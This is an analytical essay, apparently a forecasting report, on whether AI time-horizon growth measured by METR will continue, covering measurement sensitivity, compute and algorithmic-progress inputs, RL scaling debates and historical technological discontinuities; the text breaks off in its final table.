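In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the model nearest the limit of the task suite.

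| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better performance gives a shorter horizon because of the shape of the fitted curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths. Noise in the human times also tends to lengthen the horizon, since METR is likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks recorded as longest.

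METR judges that the choice of tasks in the suite is the biggest source of uncertainty, and most of the alternatives it tried give results within its already wide intervals. But the direction of these changes affects the shape of the trend more than their size does. Noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the most recent part of the curve.

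Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months. Over the next year, it rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to the 12 hours published for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months. The doubling time for that year becomes 4.1 months with the noise adjustment and 5 months with the last row of the table. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore depends on how METR analyses one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

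An error that affects all models alike moves the whole line up or down without bending it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and measured growth would be slower than actual growth.

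The dispute over 80% horizons is also mostly about how long they are, rather than how fast they grow. According to the Bayesian reanalysis, METR overstates them about tenfold, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate at any given task length. A METR researcher replied under the post that METR's method already reflects that average. On the linear trend, the stricter definition moves the projected date of a month-long 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030, but does not change the growth rate.

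Measuring tasks by how long they take people can create a bend in the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

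The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so the scale may account for some of the rapid growth in that period. It can't explain why growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes. Growth in the ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post from August 2026, suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both accelerations, because developers and benchmark designers respond to each other.

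The same post points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon in hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance over Claude Opus 4.5 than all previous progress put together. Few people believe that, which is a good reason to use a logarithmic scale. It is a weaker reason to expect ability to follow a straight line on that scale.

### Does every exponential become a sigmoid?

Sceptics of extrapolation often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that this is true but does not show when the curve will bend. His examples are forecasters who kept expecting a bend too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, but it continued at the same pace. Annual solar installations kept growing despite repeated official forecasts that they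 would level off. His leading example is Ge and colleagues, whose curve failed when the next model came out.

Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often a predicted bend fails to appear. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. Anyone who extended that trend would have been as wrong as the UN. Settling the question this way would take a sample of trends chosen without knowing how they ended.

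Alexander thinks it is best to understand what drives a trend. For those who don't, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted T years, the rule gives it a T/(T + x) chance of lasting another x. He dates the rise of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

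That answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander himself says to measure a trend's age from its last change of shape, and the rate of progress changed in 2024. By this count, the trend is about two years old and has a 50% chance of changing within the next two. The change could be in either direction, so this isn't a reason to expect slower progress, but it does make today's doubling time much less likely to last than Alexander's 22% suggests.

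The slogan also leaves out how high the ceiling is. If a horizon follows the sigmoid above, it reaches a milestone M later than the matching exponential would, by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − M/L))

With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling ten times the milestone delays it by less than three weeks. A ceiling twice the milestone delays it by four months, and one only 10% above it by 14 months. An S-curve that slows more gradually would cause longer delays. Still, a sceptic who expects an S-curve to delay a milestone by many years needs a reason to think the ceiling is below the milestone or barely above it.

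### Data that would separate the curves

More long tasks would help most, provided people have actually completed them. METR's January suite had human times for few of its longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer ones, but they also say AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. Running old models on each new suite matters too, because otherwise a change in the tasks can look like a change in the rate of progress. Collecting several timings per task and recording who attempted which tasks would reduce the noise and let researchers test for the bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

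More frequent measurements would also help, and companies have them from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models fit a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this pattern no longer fits once METR includes the internal models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on Anthropic's own index to be nearly twice as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. That interval excludes a constant rate, but this is one company's index, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Comparing two periods also can't show whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

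The Bayesian reanalysis offers a rough test based on when AI reaches a one-month horizon. A date before March 2028 would fall outside the exponential's interval, and one after October 2028 would fall outside the quadratic's. Between those dates, either could be right. Even an early date might not show that the curve bends, because four-month doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours would reach one month (720 hours) in about February 2028 without any acceleration. The time between successive doublings on a fixed set of tasks is a better guide, since it stays constant under an exponential wherever the curve starts.

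## What has kept the trend steady?

A doubling time can stay constant for decades while each doubling takes more and more work. Moore's law is the standard example. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. But in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They treat growth as a product:

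growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate hardly changed while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity per researcher fell 18-fold. The trend stayed straight because the industry kept increasing the number of researchers by roughly 7% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth should never have been the default expectation. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first, and it would be strange if the same number of people could manage it. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it makes no difference to forecasting, because keeping the next doubling on schedule still takes more researchers.

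If research productivity fell by the same percentage with each doubling of chip density, a fixed number of researchers would have taken about 12% longer over each doubling than over the one before. Chip density would have doubled only 12 times in the period when it actually doubled 25 times. A forecaster couldn't have foreseen this slowdown from the chart of chip density alone, because the chart doesn't show the number of researchers.

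### Progress per year or progress per input?

The economist Robin Hanson has forecast AI progress without using inputs. He asked AI researchers how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability over the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, with no acceleration. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and one calculation from the answers he collected between 2012 and 2017 gives 372 years.

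The result depends heavily on who answers. The same method gives 36 years when applied to all respondents in a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers, but 142 years for those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. Two thirds of the respondents also said progress was accelerating. If they are right, a straight-line extrapolation is the wrong method.

A worse problem with the 372-year figure is the amount of computing power it implies. Over the 20 years Hanson asked about, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Another 372 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 10^56. A more careful calculation, in which the world economy grows by 3.5% a year and the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, still gives about 10^53. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so the training run at the end of Hanson's extrapolation would use about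 10^76, vastly more than biological evolution used to produce human brains.

A defender of the method could reply that compute was never the constraint, since researchers with unlimited compute might still not know what to build. But the experts' percentages are also suspect. One dollar at 10% annual interest becomes $1 billion after 217 years and $10 billion after 241. Someone aiming for $10 billion who judged progress by the balance would think they were 10% of the way there after 217 years and expect to wait another two thousand, when only 24 remained. If experts judge their fields in a similar way while inputs grow exponentially, the last 90% will take far less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

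Extending METR's chart also means extrapolating a trend over calendar time. This does little harm over a year or two, because inputs have grown steadily enough for time to be a reasonable proxy for them. Over longer periods, it assumes that inputs will keep growing steadily, which the forecaster may never have examined.

### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for a leading training run | 5× |
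| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× |
| Total compute spending | 3× at OpenAI, 4× at Anthropic |
| Staff | 1.7× at OpenAI, 3× at Anthropic |
| Algorithmic progress | Best guesses from 3× to 10× or more |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. *Trends in AI* also gives annual growth of 3.5-fold in spending on chips and 1.49-fold in the compute each dollar buys. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

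Growth this fast can't continue for very long. At 3.5× a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost 275,000 times as much in ten years, which is more than twice the world's current annual output. Training compute is also growing twice as fast each year as the supply of new chips. Annual capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a large acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

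AI companies use their chips to run experiments that test which methods work, as well as to train final models. They rarely publish how much compute goes to research, so total compute spending has to serve as a proxy, although it also covers serving customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

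Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute at both companies. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on LessWrong, extends the hiring trends and finds that Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the US technology industry employs.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain entry in the table. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard earlier study, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or a gain of roughly 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates, one of about 3× a year based on the falling prices of open models, and a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

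The agreement offers limited reassurance because the estimates are so uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects published estimates with intervals that run from near zero progress to hundreds of times a year. With updated data, the 3× estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Ho's own best guess, which counts better training data as well as better algorithms, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

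The usual method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, and a single pair can give an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain if that pace held for a year.

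Even a careful version of this method may give too high a figure for the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates algorithmic progress of 16× to 60× a year for reaching a level that another model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. This saves a great deal of compute but doesn't by itself produce a model better than any before it, so these figures shouldn't be used directly to extrapolate the progress of the best models.

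Researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount of training compute that would give the same result with the old methods. With compute growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, and compute supplies 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, compute's share falls to 41%. Across Anson Ho's whole interval for algorithmic progress, the share ranges from 29% to 70%, so the trend in capability might slow by that much if compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved at the same rate.

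### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Algorithms might not keep improving regardless. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. The earlier study had estimated the total gains between 2012 and 2023, finding that a developer using 2012 methods would need about 22,000 times as much compute to match a 2023 model.

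They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each version, they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a reduction of 21.7×, but because the gains overlapped, all the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the Transformer, gave only 7.9×. Published estimates for inventions they couldn't test added less than another 10×, which put the total below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

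In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, the LSTM would have needed 352 times as much.

Another 3.7× came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Under an influential 2020 rule, often called Kaplan scaling, developers trained models on too little data. This made little difference at the model sizes originally tested, but wasted more and more compute as models grew. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper corrected it.

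Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360×. These two changes, whose value depends on scale, made up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of the gains. But it valued the switch at a single factor of about 7, and acknowledged that this could be too low if Transformers also make extra compute more productive.

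If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from a couple of inventions combined with steady growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models that differ only in how much compute goes into training them. The models' efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. A forecaster who saw only the LSTM comparison would conclude that algorithms were improving exponentially, and would expect this to continue even if compute stopped growing.

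Progress also depends on compute in a simpler way. An invention that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who lack the compute for a large one may discard it.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the LSTM results come from runs about five orders of magnitude smaller than the 2023 runs they are used to explain. Gundlach and colleagues found that moderate changes in the measured slopes alter the exact multipliers, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. The work also covers progress only through 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most recent reinforcement learning.

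Better data is another possible explanation. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Progress of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. He thinks data and scale both matter, but that neither clearly accounts for the full rate of progress.

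So a fall in compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too, but by an amount nobody has measured at the scale that matters.

### Deriving horizon growth from compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to METR's trend if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They begin with the assumption that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

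Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Next comes an equation for how A grows, borrowed from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments speed up progress, while past progress slows it down because the easy ideas have already been found. Effort and difficulty have the same opposing effects in Moore's law, except that the effort there comes from researchers rather than chips.

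If E grows at a constant rate, A settles into a constant rate as well. The growth rate of A can hold still only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at today's rates A gets most of the way there in months, so they ignore the transition. The last step is to see how the horizon responds. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then

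growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

and if training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g,

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. The equation then requires ε to be constant too, so F is a power law. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the horizon's growth rate.

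They estimate ε at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95. With these values, ten times as much compute for both training and experiments multiplies the horizon by about 7.7. The larger training run contributes a factor of 2.8, and the better algorithms that the experiments produce contribute a factor of 2.7.

### Testing the link

If ε is constant, then among models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

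A single slope for every family and benchmark explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly in part because Meta trained its Llama models of all sizes on the same text, so the amount of text per parameter fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably stayed steadier among the models METR tested. Correcting for the difference in this ratio raised the share explained to 95%, and a curve with slowly diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 97%. The paper describes the evidence as broadly consistent with its theory but not decisive.

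The test covers only ε, not the more contentious claim that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. The historical record can't settle that claim either, because compute, staff and spending have all grown exponentially at the same time, so any of them would fit a straight line about as well.

If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, the same constants imply that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about 26%, not 50%. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending on human researchers as well as compute, and get about 45%. This is close to 50% because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year in their data, so hiring accounts for little of the past growth, even though researchers have two thirds of the weight in that version.

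### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon does so seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

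The delays are this long because every doubling still needed when the slowdown starts takes longer. If five remain when compute growth falls to a third of its old rate, each takes 21 months instead of seven, and together they take almost nine years instead of just under three. The 80% horizon is delayed further because it is always two or more doublings behind the 50% horizon, and those doublings also happen at the slow rate. Diminishing returns to compute lengthen the delays. With the best-fitting curve, even a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

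The seven-year figure depends on Whitfill and colleagues' explicit assumption that compute is the only input to research. In their main model, AI systems that do research therefore can't speed it up, which rules out a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. They say their model applies only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

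Evidence since then makes the assumption harder to hold in its strict form. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists signs that AI is helping with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort, up from 2% a year earlier. That is a long way from a self-sustaining loop, and another report on the same list argues that even millions of automated researchers would struggle to divide and recombine their work. But faster growth in research labour can matter without such a loop. In the version of the model with human researchers, suppose that AI makes effective research labour grow 5× a year instead of 1.6×, while compute also grows 5×. The horizon then grows about 30% faster with no extra chips.

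The projections started from a steady seven-month doubling time, but growth has been faster since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's remeasured 214 minutes to 40 hours in about September 2027. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached 40 hours a year earlier. Either research compute grew faster than the projections assumed, or each unit of it now produces more progress than it did from 2019 to 2025. The model cannot account for the second possibility because it uses a fixed ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

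Faster growth shortens the delay from a compute slowdown, because more of the doublings happen before the slowdown starts. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026. At four months per doubling, that horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours in early 2028, about when OpenAI's projected compute growth starts to fall, so the slowdown would cause very little delay. But Naam estimated OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks at 16 minutes, which is more than nine doublings short of a work-month. Most of those doublings would still remain in 2028, even if the horizon on real work grew as fast as the one on the benchmark.

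## Do breakthroughs change the trend or are they part of it?

Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as a smooth flow. In practice, better algorithms come from particular inventions that nobody can schedule, such as the Transformer or the training methods behind reasoning models.

Some forecasters see a trend as the sum of many innovations, each with its own S-curve. By the time one levels off, others have started. If so, the measured rate of progress already includes breakthroughs, and extrapolating it assumes only that new ones will keep coming about as often.

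Others think a few rare ideas account for most progress. If so, the rate of progress over a few years depends mainly on whether one of those ideas happened to be producing gains at the time, so it is a poor guide to the years that follow.

### How many innovations make a smooth trend?

Suppose innovations arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and each eventually adds s doublings to the time horizon. A straight ramp is easier to work with than an S-curve, so let each innovation's gain build up evenly over w years. When n innovations are paying off at once,

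growth rate = n × s / w

On average, n is λ × w, and the horizon grows by λ × s doublings a year. Because breakthroughs arrive at random, n typically varies by about √(λw) in either direction, or 1/√(λw) of its average. The chance that no breakthrough is contributing to growth at a given moment is e^(−λw).

Each row of this table averages three doublings a year, with w set at two years.

| Innovations per year | Doublings from each | Typical variation in growth rate | Share of time with no growth |
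|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | ±13% | Almost none |
| 3 | 1 | ±41% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6 | ±100% | 37% |

Thirty small innovations a year produce a nearly straight line, while one large innovation every two years produces bursts and plateaus. But while a single large innovation is producing gains, the horizon grows at exactly three doublings a year, the same as the average rate in the top row. A forecaster therefore can't tell from two years of steady growth which row applies, and the trend since the first reasoning models is only about two years old.

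Gundlach and colleagues' results favour the bottom row, since the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain they could explain. But the benefits of both arrived over many years, as compute grew, and a few big ideas can produce a smooth trend if the gains from each are spread over enough time. If w is ten years instead of two, even the bottom row has five innovations contributing at once on average, and growth stops less than 1% of the time.

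### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for abrupt progress in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity. The investigation called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

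*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends it covers had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. All the large, robust discontinuities came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge.

The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, a trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate count of big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of these, or 8% of all 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

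These thresholds are far too high for a trend as fast as AI's. At one doubling every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A jump worth one year of progress would multiply the time horizon by eight and halve the wait for a milestone two years away, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. It didn't count AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that launched the deep learning boom, either, although it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

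The changes in growth rate that AI Impacts recorded are more useful here. After the discovery of a new family of superconductors, growth in the record temperature for superconduction increased from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. The doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Grace suggests that a change in the growth rate is often the more basic event, and that the jump is just its beginning.

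Progress can also stop after it speeds up. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Some jumps happen because steady progress crosses a threshold. Planes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Something similar could happen with AI if a job becomes automatable only when a model can do every part of it. The time horizon could then grow smoothly while the number of jobs AI can do rises suddenly.

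### Were reasoning models a temporary boost?

Reasoning models could have given AI a one-time jump, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, or a temporary rise while developers scaled up a new method. The best ECI score has kept growing faster than it did before these models. That doesn't fit a jump alone, after which growth would have returned to its old rate.

It is harder to tell whether the faster rate will last. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues suggested that the fast growth since 2024 might come from "agency training", which uses reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to carry out long sequences of actions. They acknowledged that growth might slow once the easy gains from this training ran out. But they thought agency training was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level, because it might lengthen horizons with less compute than pretraining.

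In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord makes a detailed case for a temporary boost. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

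Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking gives a similar gain. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, he concludes that matching one of those steps would take about a million times as much RL compute.

Developers could at first scale up RL with little effect on total training compute, because RL used so little of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If RL goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after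 that the total grows almost in proportion to RL. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so each further tenfold increase in RL would take about 17 months, whereas OpenAI took less than a year to increase it tenfold from o1 to o3.

The problem with longer thinking is that it makes every use of the model more expensive. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. Longer thinking accounted for 82% of the gain on a set of hard mathematics problems, 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock AIME. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much text per answer.

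### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning models gain much of their ability from longer outputs, but doubts that the high costs will last. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models catch up, chips improve and models reason more concisely. At that rate, a task that had become 30 times as expensive would return to its old price in a year and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because distilled models do disproportionately well on them. Even with such price declines, the newest capabilities would be expensive at launch, which could delay their widespread use.

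Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord read the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also make RL much more productive.

Khatri and colleagues found that a model's score rises along a sigmoid as RL compute increases, with a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Their best recipe followed its predicted curve closely up to twice the compute used to fit it. So each method they tested levelled off, but a better method could level off higher, much as the many-innovations view would predict.

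A ceiling is hard to estimate from results far below it, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the compute range was too small to estimate the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a curve with no ceiling both fitted the results almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, and predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so even the mathematics predictions would be reliable only about that far ahead.

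### What happened in 2026

Ord gave a rough timetable in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion that February. He expected scaling up compute to become about half as important to AI progress. But he thought RL could grow another tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that, so he predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

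The slight slowdown hasn't shown up in the main public measures. The best ECI score has stayed close to its trend. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon in September 2026 was 11 times GPT-5's remeasured horizon from August 2025, although the new task suite may account for some of that increase.

On Ord's figures, more RL compute probably explains only a small part of the growth. If a millionfold increase in RL compute helps as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, then a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how horizons respond to training compute, that would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, and a hundredfold increase in RL compute would only double it. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that either Ord's estimate of the returns to RL is too low or most of the growth came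 from something else, such as longer thinking, better methods and data, or more pretraining.

The trend could survive the end of cheap RL if the growth came from better methods or data. If it came from longer thinking, the trend has become more expensive to sustain, and METR's chart would not show this because it doesn't count cost. Ord himself expected that METR's horizons might keep rising for that reason. OpenAI's pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, so this older method may have replaced RL as the source of some of the growth.

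Ord accepts that new methods may keep arriving in time to produce a long trend made of stacked S-curves, but he doubts that we can rely on this. The 2026 results count against an early end to the boost, but his main prediction is for 2027 and later, so it is too early to tell whether the faster rate is permanent.

### Do present methods need another breakthrough?

Some critics think no amount of scaling will take today's methods to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab, regards language models as a dead end and works on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with systems that handle explicit symbols and rules. Their claims are about human-level intelligence, so rising benchmark scores don't refute them.

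AI companies pay for special training environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job from experience and feedback, as people do. The spending suggests to him that such learning isn't close.

Patel's example is a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every lab prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of small tasks like this, so building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. He expects AI to be able to do almost all knowledge work within the next decade or two, but not through the current approach alone.

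Learning on the job may not require a separate breakthrough. Developers can teach a common skill once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas employers have to train each person. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new employee does. If so, learning on the job would come with longer horizons.

Patel would answer that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which no general training run will cover. METR's tasks can't be used to settle this because they are designed to require little context. A better test would give a model the same job for several months, without its developer retraining it, and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee.

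Past bottlenecks can support arguments for or against extrapolating the trend. Patel lists general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning as abilities that people once thought would be enough for human-level AI. Developers made great progress on all of them without a long halt in the trend, which favors extrapolation. But each time, the remaining gap to human-level AI turned out to be larger than people had thought. Patel expects the same to happen with learning on the job.

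### Forecasting around a breakthrough with no date

Suppose a trend projects that AI will reach some milestone in four years, but reaching it may also require a breakthrough. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, which averages to roughly one major breakthrough every six years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of waiting more than x years for the next one is e^(−x/6).

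| What the milestone needs | Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend alone | 4 years | 0% | 0% |
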